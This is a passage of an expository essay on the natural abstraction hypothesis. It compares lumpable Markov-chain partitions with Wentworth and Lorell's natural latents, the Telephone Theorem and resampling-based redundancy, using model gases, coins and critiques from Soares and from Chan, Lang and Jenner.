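2. Arrangements with a count of 19 have an even larger chance of reaching 20, while those with lower counts have none, so 19 must be separate too.
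3. The same argument continues down to 0, and a matching one runs upwards from 21.

Every acceptable partition must therefore separate states with different counts. The partition by count has a closure error of 0.01, so it is the unique coarsest acceptable partition at every tolerance from 0.01 to just below 0.245. Exact lumpability required 441 blocks here, so a moderate tolerance gives a more natural result. Wentworth expects this kind of discreteness of natural abstractions.

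This stability holds only over some time scales. If we check the gas only every 20 steps, neighbouring counts give forecasts that differ by roughly 0.1. At that tolerance, the boundaries between blocks can start to shift, as they do for a, b and c. By roughly 130 steps, the gauge's original two blocks are accurate enough on their own. A natural variable should probably be the best choice over a wide range of time scales, but not over all of them.

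A harder problem is that arbitrary variables can be stable too. In the two-speed gas, the chance that the parity of 17 chosen molecules changes depends on which molecules they are but not on where they are. The parity therefore has zero closure error, which is lower than the count's. The chamber of a single molecule also has zero closure error.

Under other disturbances, the count is the better macrovariable. Suppose all the molecules are alike but crowding drives them out of a chamber, so that a picked molecule moves with probability equal to the fraction of all molecules that are in its chamber.

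| Variable | Closure error with two speeds | Closure error with crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the left | 0.01 | 0 |
| Chamber of one molecule | 0 | 0.024 |
| Parity of 17 molecules | 0 | 0.25 |

The count is exactly lumpable again, while the parity becomes much harder to predict from its own value. The single molecule's figure looks small only because one molecule rarely moves, but its chance of changing chambers varies by a factor of 40 depending on how crowded its chamber is.

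Crowding is closer to how molecules of a single substance behave, since they interact with one another but don't each have a built-in speed. Stability is therefore most convincing as evidence when it holds under realistic changes to the dynamics as well as across a range of tolerances. But deciding which changes are realistic takes knowledge of physics that a single transition matrix doesn't contain.

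## Natural latents and lumpable partitions compared

A transition matrix can't show which of a gas's many lumpable variables deserve a name. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from a different object, a probability distribution over two or more parts of the world. They look for a variable that holds exactly what the parts have in common, and they call it a natural latent. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, like the unknown bias of a coin. (David Lorell is Wentworth's research collaborator.)

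*Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates the idea with an art project. Alice draws green and purple lines at random and sends Bob a copy with only the green ones. Bob adds purple lines of his own. Someone who has seen Alice's picture and wants to predict Bob's needs to remember only the green lines.

### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be the two parts and Λ the latent. An exact natural latent meets two conditions:

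- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ give no information about each other, so I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.
- *Redundancy*: each part alone determines Λ, so H(Λ|X₁) = 0 and H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

The green lines pass both tests. Alice's whole picture would fail redundancy, because Bob's picture doesn't contain her purple lines. Half of the green lines would fail mediation, because the pictures would still share the other half. Real systems rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow each of the three quantities an error of a few bits or, preferably, a small fraction of a bit.

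Some systems have no natural latent. Three flips of a coin with unknown bias are independent given the bias, but a single flip gives very little information about the bias, so the bias is not a natural latent, and no other variable is either. If 1,000 flips are split into two batches of 500, either batch gives a good estimate of the bias, which makes the bias an approximate natural latent between the batches. Each part has to be large enough to give a good estimate of what the parts share.

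A table of joint probabilities, with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂, shows when an exact natural latent exists. With the rows and columns suitably reordered, the non-zero entries must fall into rectangles that share no row or column, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent inside each rectangle. The latent is the label of the rectangle.

Information theorists already knew this structure. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) concerns the common randomness two people can extract when one sees only X₁ and the other only X₂. This amount never exceeds the mutual information, and equals it only when the table has the form above. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) compares both with a quantity Wyner defined, the least information a mediator must carry about the pair. All three are equal in the same special case. If every entry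 in the table is positive, the two people can extract no common randomness, however strongly X₁ and X₂ are correlated. A little noise can therefore destroy an exact natural latent, much as a slight random change to the probabilities destroys exact lumpability.

### What the translation theorem guarantees

The central theorem concerns two latents over the same parts. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and each part determines Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′. One can picture Λ as the only pipe between X₁ and X₂, so anything present at both ends must also be in the pipe. With errors included,

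H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

The proof starts from the fact that knowing both Λ and X₁ leaves at most H(Λ′|X₁) of uncertainty about Λ′. So H(Λ′|Λ) is at most H(Λ′|X₁) plus the information X₁ adds about Λ′ once Λ is known. This is no more than the information X₁ adds about X₂ and Λ′ together, which is at most I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂).

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. Every bias is equally likely beforehand. The first batch determines her note, and the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, because the majority is unlikely to change unless the coin is nearly fair. The bias mediates exactly, so it must determine the note to within 0.058 bits. (The paper's simpler formula counts the larger redundancy error twice and gives 0.12.)

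Since a natural latent meets both conditions, every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other and differ only in their labels. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses this result as the basis for communication between agents. Two lumpable partitions, however, need not determine each other. In the 40-molecule gas, all of the trillion parities are lumpable, but any two of them are statistically independent at equilibrium.

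The translation theorem applies the result to two agents, Alice and Bob, under three assumptions:

- They divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
- They assign the same probabilities to the possible values of X₁ and X₂.
- Each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂.

Bob's latent can otherwise be anything. Alice can be certain that hers is a function of his if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" part follows from the theorem above. For the "only if" part, Bob might use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ mediates between itself and X₂, or he might use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of his in both cases, each part must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

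This is a strong result for such a short proof, and it is the kind of guarantee the natural abstraction hypothesis needs. But it only runs in one direction, so Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's lacks, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the function that connects them. The third assumption also rules out many ordinary observers. For example, the theorem doesn't cover someone who follows one grain of dust and ignores the rest of a gas, because their model of the grain, though accurate, explains almost none of the connection between the gas now and the gas a moment later.

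### Noisy latents and deterministic ones

In the March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy. For two parts it requires

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = 0 and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = 0

Each part must give as much information about Λ as the two parts together, but it doesn't have to determine Λ. A latent that meets this condition and mediation is a *stochastic* natural latent, and it is *deterministic* if each part also determines Λ. A stochastic latent can contain irrelevant noise, such as the green lines plus the result of an unrelated coin toss. Its guarantee is also weaker, because Alice's latent is a function of Bob's with some randomness added, and Alice needs the extra assumption that the two latents are connected only through the observations.

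Each microstate belongs to exactly one block of a partition, so only deterministic latents are directly comparable to lumpable partitions. The comparison would be incomplete if a system could have a good stochastic latent but no good deterministic one.

In the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a reader gave an everyday example. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goosebumps. Given the temperature, the two are roughly independent, and neither reveals the exact temperature. If both change at about the same temperature, someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the goosebumps. The temperature is thus a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic latent is coarser and records only which side of the changeover the temperature is on.

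Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that such a replacement always exists, and in August 2025 they published a proof. One of its steps turned out to be invalid, and they couldn't repair it. A year later, Lorell used AI models to find a new proof, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values, and any latent Λ, there is a function Γ of X₁ and X₂ such that

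I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)]

The constant C is the same for every distribution. Lorell's first proof had C = 1771, and several people later reduced it to 96. Numerical searches suggest the smallest possible value is around 2, and it can't be below about 1.95.

The size of C matters in practice. Suppose X₁ and X₂ share one bit. A latent that never varies has no redundancy error but leaves the whole bit unexplained, so its total error is one bit. With C = 96, the theorem improves on that only if the stochastic errors total less than about 0.01 bits. If C turns out to be 2, a total of less than half a bit would be enough. The proof settles the exact relationship between the two definitions, but for now it gives little help with rough approximations.

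### The two conditions side by side

To compare a natural latent with a lumpable partition, let the two parts be the microstate now, X, and the microstate one step later, X′. Let Z and Z′ be the blocks that contain them.

| Condition | In symbols | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Lumpability | I(X;Z′\|Z) = 0 for every starting distribution | Transition probabilities |
| Mediation | I(X;X′\|Z) = 0 | Transition probabilities and the distribution of X |
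| Redundancy | H(Z\|X′) = 0 | Transition probabilities and the distribution of X |

Mediation is the harder condition to meet, because the present block must be enough for predicting the next microstate and not just the next block. Since Z′ is a function of X′,

I(X;Z′|Z) ≤ I(X;X′|Z)

If the right-hand side is zero and every microstate has positive probability, all microstates in a block have the same probability of moving to each block at the next step. An exact natural latent between successive microstates therefore gives a lumpable partition. In the approximate case, the mediation error limits how many bits the microstate could add to a forecast of the next block.

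The reverse doesn't hold, even for partitions that mediate perfectly. Take two blocks, A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}. At each step the system switches block with probability c and otherwise stays in its block. Either way, it lands on one of the two microstates in the resulting block with equal probability. The partition is lumpable for every c. The present block also mediates exactly, because the microstate within it has no effect on the next step. Redundancy is where c matters. If all four microstates are equally likely at the start, the uncertainty about the old block given the new microstate is

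H(Z|X′) = −c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂(1 − c)

| Switching probability | Steps between observations | Uncertainty about the old block (bits) | Information the two microstates share (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.987 | 0.013 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |

The third column is the redundancy error of the block, and the last column is the mediation error of the empty latent. In the first row, the block is a good natural latent and the empty latent is a poor one. In the last two rows, the reverse is true. With ten steps between observations, neither is a good natural latent. The partition is exactly lumpable in every row.

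The starting distribution can also change the answer. If the system is certain to start in A, the two microstates share no information, so the empty latent is exact for any value of c. Unlike the lumpability of a partition, the naturalness of a latent depends on the pair of observations and what is known about them.

Natural latents over space can also fail to be lumpable. Suppose two screens display the current toss in the coin-toss chain. That toss is an exact natural latent between the screens, since either screen determines it and they have nothing else in common. But the partition by current toss isn't lumpable, since microstates with the same current toss can lead to different next tosses.

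### Where the two overlap

A quantity that never changes satisfies both definitions most easily. It is lumpable because the system stays in the same block with probability one. It is redundant because its value can be computed from either the earlier or the later microstate. It satisfies mediation only after enough time has passed that, given its value, the earlier microstate provides no further information about the later one.

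For instance, when c is zero, the two-block system never leaves its block. If it switches to the other microstate in the block with probability 0.1 at each step, then after one step the old microstate gives 0.53 bits about the new one beyond what the block gives. After ten steps it gives only 0.008 bits, and the block is a good natural latent.

This only works if the system is aperiodic within each block. If it changed microstate at every step, the current microstate and the elapsed time would determine the starting microstate, and the mediation error would stay at one bit.

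Periodic systems can have natural latents that aren't conserved. In the row of three light bulbs, the number that are on alternates between odd and even. The pattern now and the pattern five seconds later share that one bit of information and less than 0.0001 bits more. Whether the number is odd or even is therefore an almost perfect natural latent across time, although it changes every second. The exact number of bulbs that are on includes detail that is lost within the five seconds, though it seems the more obvious description.

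In most interesting cases, conservation is only approximate. Wentworth and Lorell describe a chain with *timescale separation*, where over some number of steps one component of the state almost certainly stays fixed while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The fixed component is then an approximate natural latent between the start and the end. A large magnet below its critical temperature behaves this way. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses the Ising model on a square grid to make a related point about space. When neighbouring spins influence each other only weakly, distant regions are independent and the empty latent is natural. When the influence is strong enough, most spins line up, and any large region reveals their common direction, which becomes the natural latent in place of the empty one.

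In one of Wentworth's examples, a Markov chain with six states, the two criteria treat short and long time scales differently. From state 1 the system can stay put or move to state 2 or state 5. Once it enters the group {2, 3, 4} or the group {5, 6}, it never leaves that group. From 6 it always goes to 5, while from 5 it usually goes to 6 and occasionally stays. The abstract model keeps only the group and makes predictions as if every state in {5, 6} were 6.

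Suppose "usually" means with probability 0.9, and the system is in state 6. Two steps later, it will be back in state 6 with probability 0.9. But the abstract model treats the state in between as 6 when it is really 5, so it predicts with certainty that the system will end up in 5. After 50 steps, however, starting in 5 instead of 6 changes the final probabilities by only about 0.005, so the group is practically all one needs to know.

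Wentworth presents this as an abstraction that answers long-range queries and fails on short-range ones. Yet the partition into {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5, 6} is exactly lumpable, so the present group gives the correct probabilities for the next group at every step. The short-range failure concerns the microstates, so only someone who wants to know the system's exact state, rather than just its group, has to wait 50 steps.

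The example also shows why mediation isn't enough for a natural latent. If the system may start in state 1, the label "state 1" helps predict the distant future, because the system could still end up in either group. But a later microstate in one of the groups doesn't determine whether the system started in state 1 or was in that group all along, so the three-way label is not a natural latent between the two times. If the system can only start inside one of the two groups, the label is a natural latent to a very good approximation.

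### The model gas with known and unknown density

Although natural latents are unique up to relabelling, those between two moments don't pick the count out of the Ehrenfest gas's trillion lumpable variables. With 40 molecules and q = 1/2, the count explains only about 2.2 of the 36.3 bits that successive microstates share, and the chamber of a single molecule explains 0.9, so both leave more than 34 bits unexplained. At long gaps the two microstates share little information, only about 0.001 bits after 200 steps. The count explains one fortieth of that, the same as each single molecule, and the empty latent is better than any of them.

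This is more a feature of the model than of gases. In a real isolated gas, the total energy outlasts the microscopic details, which is why *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives energy as a natural latent between distant times. In the Ehrenfest model, the imbalance between the chambers doesn't outlast the microscopic details.

The gas can also be divided by molecules instead of by time. With 1,000 molecules, let the two parts be the positions of the first 500 and of the second 500. At equilibrium each molecule is equally likely to be in either chamber, regardless of the others, so the two halves share no information and the natural latent is again empty. The independence is even simpler in continuous time, where *The pseudo-quantum representation of finite reversible Markov chains* (2026) treats the model as separate two-state chains, one for each molecule, and an observer sees only their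 total.

Conditioning on the total count here creates about five bits of dependence between halves that were independent. Someone who knows that 503 molecules are on the left, and then finds 240 of them in the first half, can conclude that the second half has 263. *Natural Latents: The Math* warns about the same mistake with dice. The exact frequencies in a series of rolls are not a natural latent, because the frequencies and all but one of the rolls together determine the last roll.

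Now suppose nobody knows where the wall between the chambers stands. At each step, one molecule is placed in the left chamber with probability p and otherwise in the right, where p is the left chamber's share of the volume and could be anything from 0 to 1. Given p, the two halves are independent at equilibrium, and each half gives an estimate of p with a standard error of about 0.02 when p is near one half. Therefore p is an approximate natural latent between the halves. It is also the expected fraction of molecules on the left, so it stands in for the density.

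The approximation looks good but is rough when measured in bits. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, the two halves share about 3.4 bits of information. Someone who has seen one half learns another half a bit about p from the second. This would be true even with a million molecules, because doubling the data always sharpens the estimate by the same factor. Rounding p more coarsely makes the halves agree more often but leaves more of their shared information unexplained. Wentworth and Lorell accept approximations of this kind for the biased coin and the die, and the shared information grows with the number of molecules while the half-bit stays the same.

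The two criteria thus favour different variables for what looks like the same gas. When p is known, the count is lumpable and the halves share no latent. When p is unknown and is part of the microstate, the count alone is no longer lumpable, because its odds of rising or falling depend on p. The coarsest lumpable description that includes the count is the pair of count and p. The density is a natural latent, and it is also conserved because the wall never moves.

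A person who built the box and a person who found it would have different natural latents, even though the molecules behave the same way for both. This is consistent with the translation theorem, because the two people assign different probabilities to what they will see. Natural latents therefore do less well than lumpability at making naturalness independent of the observer. Natural latents also depend on how the system is divided into parts. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes two gas-filled pistons that push against each other. Across distant regions inside one piston, the natural latent consists of temperature, pressure and density. Across the two pistons, it is pressure alone, or temperature if the pistons exchange heat instead of pushing.

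Choosing parts is similar to choosing a seed partition, but it admits far fewer arbitrary variables. An observer can choose the parity of 17 scattered molecules as a seed, and it is already lumpable. For that parity to be a natural latent, the observer would have to find at least two parts of the world that each contain a record of it and have almost nothing else in common.

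## Redundant information and conserved quantities

Before he settled on natural latents, Wentworth had two other ways to identify important information. The first was to find information that is preserved over long distances, and the second was to find information that an observer could reconstruct after losing part of the system. Both can be stated in terms of Markov chains, which makes them easy to compare with lumpability.

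### The Telephone Theorem

In the party game Telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and whatever they fail to pass on almost perfectly is soon lost. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* applies this to physical systems. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates two parts of a system, so that someone who knows the blanket learns nothing about one part from the other. The warmth of a toaster, for instance, reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air, and each layer is a blanket between what lies inside it and what lies outside. Nested blankets M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on form a Markov chain, so information about the first can only fall:

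I(M₀;M₁) ≥ I(M₀;M₂) ≥ I(M₀;M₃) ≥ …

These numbers can't go below zero, so they approach a limit. Far enough out, each layer passes on almost all the information the previous one still had.

The theorem says what lossless transmission requires. For variables with finitely many values, Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* shows that Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ give equal amounts of information about M₀ exactly when there are functions f and g such that

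f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability one

and these functions keep everything the two layers reveal about M₀. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. We can let f(m) be the list of probabilities for M₀ given that Mₙ = m, and define g in the same way for the next layer. If nothing is lost between the layers, any two values that can occur together must give the same list.

The constraint only has to hold in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match the length of a first one, then two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, so no string exactly matches its parent. But the errors partly cancel when the lengths in a generation are averaged, and they cancel more in later generations because there are more strings. The average therefore differs from the first string's length by an error with standard deviation below σ,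 however many generations pass.

In a comment on the theorem, Lang summarized it, uncharitably by his own account, as showing that the probabilities for M₀ are all one needs to keep and that they eventually stop changing. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find a compact quantity, such as temperature, that could stand in for those probabilities. *Natural Abstractions*, the critique Lang wrote with Chan and Jenner, adds that most useful abstractions matter only at moderate distances. A gear's speed is relevant to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy.

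### What a finite chain remembers

If the blankets are successive microstates of a finite Markov chain, we can identify exactly what information about the starting microstate lasts. A *closed class* is a set of microstates that can all reach one another and that the system can't leave. In an aperiodic closed class, the probabilities approach the same stationary distribution from every starting point, so eventually the only information left is which class the system is in. A periodic class splits into phases that the system visits in a fixed order. Anyone who knows the present phase and the number of steps taken can work out the original phase, but no other information about the starting point within the class lasts. If the system starts outside every closed class, the class it ends up in may still give some information about where it began.

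Within the closed classes, grouping microstates by class and phase gives a lumpable partition, because all microstates in a block move to the same next block with certainty. A system can have many other lumpable partitions that preserve no lasting information about its initial state. For example, an irreducible, aperiodic chain has only one class and one phase, so its state eventually carries no information about where it started.

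The Ehrenfest gas shows how severe this is. At each step, the expected parity of a set S of molecules, written as +1 or −1, is multiplied by 1 − 2q|S|/n. Information about the original parity lasts forever only if this factor is 1 or −1. If the gas moves at all, this requires q = 1 and a set S that contains every molecule. The Telephone Theorem therefore excludes all but at most one of the 1.1 trillion parities. It also excludes the number of molecules on the left, because the only information about that number that can last is whether it was odd or even, and even that lasts only when q = 1.

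### Redundancy as what survives resampling

Wentworth's second definition, from *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, doesn't require a direction in which information travels. Any small patch of a gear's surface gives a good estimate of the gear's speed. An observer who lost all data on one patch could recover the speed from the others, but not how the atoms in the lost patch were jostling.

Redundant information is the information about the original values of variables X₁, …, Xₙ that remains in their values after many resampling steps. Each step replaces the value of one randomly chosen variable with a new value drawn from its probability distribution given the current values of all the others.

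This procedure is a Markov chain, known as Gibbs sampling, whose microstates are the possible configurations of all n variables. A deleted value can always come back unchanged, so the chain is aperiodic. The original joint distribution is stationary and gives every possible configuration a positive probability, so the chain can always return to a configuration it has left. The only information about the starting configuration that survives in the long run is therefore its *communicating class*, the set of configurations that the chain can reach from it.

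A partition is *conserved* if the chain never moves from one block to another. Two configurations that can reach each other must share a block in every conserved partition. The communicating classes are therefore the finest conserved partition, and every other conserved partition merges some of them. Since a conserved partition is always lumpable, redundancy amounts to lumpability on a different chain, with the added requirement that nothing moves between blocks. This requirement makes the finest partition informative. Without it, the finest lumpable partition is still unique, but it is always the trivial one that puts each microstate in its own block.

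For the gas, the resampling chain is the Ehrenfest model with q = 1/2. Because the molecules are independent at equilibrium, resampling picks one at random and puts it on the left or the right with equal probability, so it changes chamber half the time. The chain has over a trillion lumpable partitions but only one communicating class, so no information about the gas is redundant.

Resampling one variable at a time can also count too much information as redundant. Take two fair coin flips and a third bit that records whether they match. Any two of the three bits are independent, so no bit is a copy of another. But any two determine the third, so resampling never changes anything, and the definition counts the full two bits of entropy as redundant. If we redraw two of the bits at once, all the information is eventually lost. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest resampling several variables together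 for a similar reason, since the information that matters in practice is present in many variables, not just two.

Lang also worried that resampling depends on the observer, because the new values come from the observer's probabilities. This matters less in the exact case, because the communicating classes depend only on which configurations are possible. Two observers who agree on the possible configurations will find the same classes, even if they assign those configurations different probabilities.

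### Common information between two variables

With two variables, we can draw the classes using a dot for each value of X and each value of Y, and a line between an X dot and a Y dot if those values can occur together. Resampling Y while keeping X fixed can move the system to another line from the same X dot. The communicating classes are the connected pieces of the drawing, and *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* also calls them communicating classes.

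The entropy of the label that says which piece the system is in is the common randomness that two people can extract from X and Y, known as the *Gács–Körner common information*. It can also be written as

C(X;Y) = max H(Z), where Z = f(X) = g(Y)

The maximum is taken over every variable Z that X and Y each determine. *A Logarithmic Decomposition for Information* (2023) extends the definition to more than two variables, each of which must determine Z. This requirement is stricter than surviving one-at-a-time resampling, which needs only two copies of the information.

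Suppose X can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, Y can be a, b, c or d, and six pairs are equally likely: 1a, 1b, 2b, 3c, 4c and 4d. The drawing has two pieces, one containing 1, 2, a and b and the other containing 3, 4, c and d. Resampling can turn 1a into 1b and then into 2b, but never into 3c. The common information is one bit, and the mutual information is about 1.25 bits.

The label also captures all the information about X and Y that any other redundant variable could carry. Wentworth and Lorell give the argument in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025). If X and Y each give as much information about some variable as both do together, then any values x and y that can occur together must give the same probabilities for that variable. Lines join such values, so those probabilities must be the same throughout a connected piece.

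If the pair 2c now occurs one time in a million, it joins the two pieces, and the common information falls from one bit to zero, while the mutual information hardly changes. Noise can have this effect without making every combination possible. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) uses the weaker condition that enough pairs are possible to connect the drawing.

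### Noise and finite systems

Nearly every real measurement has some noise, so almost nothing would count as redundant under the exact definition. Wentworth gives the example of a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, resampling either one given the other restores the original result. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, repeated resampling soon erases that result.

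Suppose each record is independently wrong 10% of the time, and each round redraws all the records given the coin, then the coin given the records. Adding more records makes the coin's value much less likely to change in each round.

| Number of records | Chance that a round changes the coin | Rounds until the correlation with the original coin halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 0.0005 | about 650 |
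| 21 | 0.0000025 | about 141,000 |

In each case, the exact redundant information is zero. But with 21 records, the errors in individual records vanish after one round, while the coin's value lasts for more than 100,000 rounds. Almost any cutoff between those two time scales leads to the same conclusion about what is redundant.

The gap isn't always so wide. In another of Wentworth's examples, n people measure a stick, each with an error of about σ. Resampling makes their average drift by around σ/√n per round, so it takes roughly n rounds to drift by σ. Here the observer has to decide how much precision matters. In the gas, slowness doesn't distinguish the imbalance between the chambers from the position of a single molecule, because both fade at the same rate.

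Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute questioned Wentworth on this point and published a review in March 2023. He shared the hope that concepts such as "window" might resemble energy in a gas, which even a superintelligence would need for long-range predictions unless it could simulate every particle. But the theorem he examined required infinitely many variables, and there are only finitely many windows. He also constructed an infinite example in which the mutual information differed from the limit of its values in finite approximations. The same happens with the coin, which endless resampling erases for any finite number of records but which would survive with infinitely many.

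Soares considered this shortcoming fatal to the result as it stood, though he thought a repaired version was plausible and worth having. He noted that physicists often use equations that work in finite cases and ignore trouble at infinity, whereas Wentworth's theorem worked at infinity but gave no interesting results for finite cases. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism, replying that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations. In his response to Chan, Lang and Jenner, who had raised the same objection, he called such approximations "clearly the right way to go".

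A second gap was in Wentworth's argument that distant parts of a system become independent once the conserved information is known. The argument relied on a claim that resampling preserves the system's local structure, and Wentworth later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of this claim was incorrect.

In May 2023, Wentworth found an exact result for finite systems. If the resampling runs for T steps and never redraws neighbouring variables in the same step, the final values in any regions at least 2T links apart are independent given the starting configuration. But the starting configuration contains much irrelevant detail, and he still had to find a way to compress it.

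Progress since then has depended on how one measures error. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell argued in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that if a variable is nearly redundant between X₁ and X₂, replacing it with a new version drawn using X₂ alone could increase the redundancy error at most ninefold. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found counterexamples in which the increase has no upper limit. The original argument measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra code length from using one probability distribution when another is correct.

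That October, Lorell repaired the result in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average. Under this measure, the new errors are at most five times the sum of the old ones. Lorell left open whether it is the right measure for latents in general.

Uniqueness is also harder to guarantee when redundancy is only approximate. Wentworth and Lorell offered their bounty for a proof that an approximate counterpart to the connected-piece label always exists, meaning one variable that contains nearly everything any nearly redundant variable contains. A commenter sketched a reason for doubt. With n independent pairs of noisy copies, the shared part of each pair may be within the tolerance, but the errors add up in a variable that combines all n parts, and for large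 enough n their total exceeds any fixed tolerance.

### Requiring both properties

Lumpability concerns how a variable changes over time, and redundancy concerns how many parts of the system record it at one moment. A variable can have either property without the other:

| | Redundant | Not redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Lumpable | The speed of a freely spinning gear | The parity of 17 gas molecules |
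| Not lumpable | A bit shown on many screens, whose next value is set by a hidden bit | Whether a row of three light bulbs is completely dark |

The gear's speed is conserved, apart from friction, and can be measured from any patch of its metal. But a variable can be both redundant and lumpable without being conserved. An example is a bit that appears on every screen and flips with probability 0.1 at each step.

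Requiring a variable to be both redundant and lumpable would remove the worst of the arbitrary variables that lumpability allows, including the trillion parities and the position of a single molecule. The position of a visible grain of dust would still qualify, because any cluster of the grain's atoms shows where it is, and its drift is close to a Markov chain over intervals long enough that its earlier velocity no longer matters. Lumpability alone couldn't justify treating the grain and the molecule differently. The density of a gas approximately meets both requirements when the position of the wall between the chambers is unknown.

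Requiring a variable to be both redundant and lumpable excludes some good concepts. The number of molecules on the left isn't redundant when the wall's position is known, though it is the variable a physicist would choose. A central bank's interest rate appears in thousands of places, but its next value depends on inflation and on discussions that can't be inferred from the current rate. The rate is therefore redundant but not lumpable, like the bit on the screens, yet few people would call it an unnatural concept. Adding the hidden causes could make the description lumpable, but those causes may not be recorded in many places.

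The combined test can also leave more than one variable. If two redundant quantities are both conserved, every function of them passes, including the weighted sums of a gear's speed and temperature that worried Chan, Lang and Jenner. Choosing the finest variable that passes would exclude these mixtures, but there may be no single finest one. Suppose every screen shows the two bits U and V from the earlier example, while the coin that decides whether they flip together stays hidden. The finest redundant variable is the pair, which isn't lumpable. U and V each pass both tests, but no variable that includes both can pass.

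## Whether learners should converge on the same state space

A variable can be lumpable, redundant or both without any learner ever using it. If lumpability is to explain why people and very different machines would arrive at the same summaries, the argument has to go roughly as follows:

1. The environment has lumpable partitions that are useful to a learner.
2. Training pushes learners towards those partitions.
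3. Training pushes different learners towards the same ones.
4. Human concepts are among them.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. For example, all machines might settle on the same lumpable description, but one that people never use.

### What a coarse description saves

Many systems have lumpable partitions, and the model gas has far too many. How useful they are depends on what a learner saves by adopting one. Rosas works this out for an observer who never sees the gas directly. Each molecule has a sensor that reports its chamber and errs with a fixed probability. The observer maintains a *belief state*, which gives the probability of every possible state of the system in light of the readings so far. After each step the observer carries these probabilities forward and reweights them by how well each state fits the new reading:

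new b(x) ∝ P(reading | x) × Σ_x′ p(x|x′) b(x′)

Beliefs about the microstate of n molecules consist of 2ⁿ numbers, and Rosas estimates that updating them once takes on the order of 2²ⁿ operations. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about fourteen days per update for 40 molecules, and forty thousand years for 50. An observer who instead adds up the readings and tracks only the number of molecules on the left has beliefs consisting of n + 1 numbers, which the same machine could update in a few femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ seconds each).

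The fourteen-day figure overstates the difference because it is based on multiplying by every entry of the transition matrix, and most entries are zero. Each arrangement of 40 molecules can lead to only 41 arrangements, including itself. A program that skipped the zeros would finish in about 45 microseconds, though it would still have to store a trillion numbers. The coarse method takes far less computation on either estimate.

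This works because the molecules and their sensors are interchangeable and the observer's initial beliefs are symmetric across molecules. If some sensors were more reliable than others, the total reading would depend on which molecules were on the left, and the observer couldn't update beliefs about the count exactly from the totals alone.

Rosas acknowledges that the coarse beliefs that allow this saving can be less informative about the count itself. Suppose two molecules hardly ever move, their sensors err 10% of the time, and all four arrangements are equally likely at first. Two rounds of readings each put exactly one molecule on the left. If it is the same molecule in both rounds, the probability that exactly one is on the left is 0.976. If it is a different molecule each time, two of the four readings must be wrong, and the probability is only 0.5. An observer who kept only the totals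 would assign a probability of 0.954 in both cases.

Beliefs about the parity of 17 molecules need only two numbers, so saving memory isn't in itself a reason to track the count instead, but sensor noise is. If sensors err 10% of the time, one round of readings gives the correct parity only 51% of the time, because any odd number of errors reverses it. The same round gives the number of molecules on the left with a standard error of about 2.4. Learners with noisy sensors therefore have reason to ignore most of the trillion parities, although a single tagged molecule is still easy to follow, because its sensor is right 90% of the time.

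### What the learner has to predict

A learner that must predict every observation needs the causal states of what it sees. If it sees all 40 molecules exactly, these are the trillion microstates. The learner can work out the parity of any 17 molecules from its state just as well as it can work out the count. Training for perfect prediction therefore favours the finest description of the gas, and only a limit on the learner's memory, computation or senses would favour a coarser one.

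A learner that predicts only rewards can discard much more. For an agent that can act, two states are bisimilar if, whatever the agent does, they give the same reward and the same probability of moving to each class of bisimilar states. One can find these classes by refining a seed partition as before, but with a seed that groups states by reward and a check for each action. In a gas of four molecules, an agent rewarded whenever more than half are on the left needs the full count of molecules on the left, while an agent rewarded when molecule 3 is on the left needs only that molecule's position.

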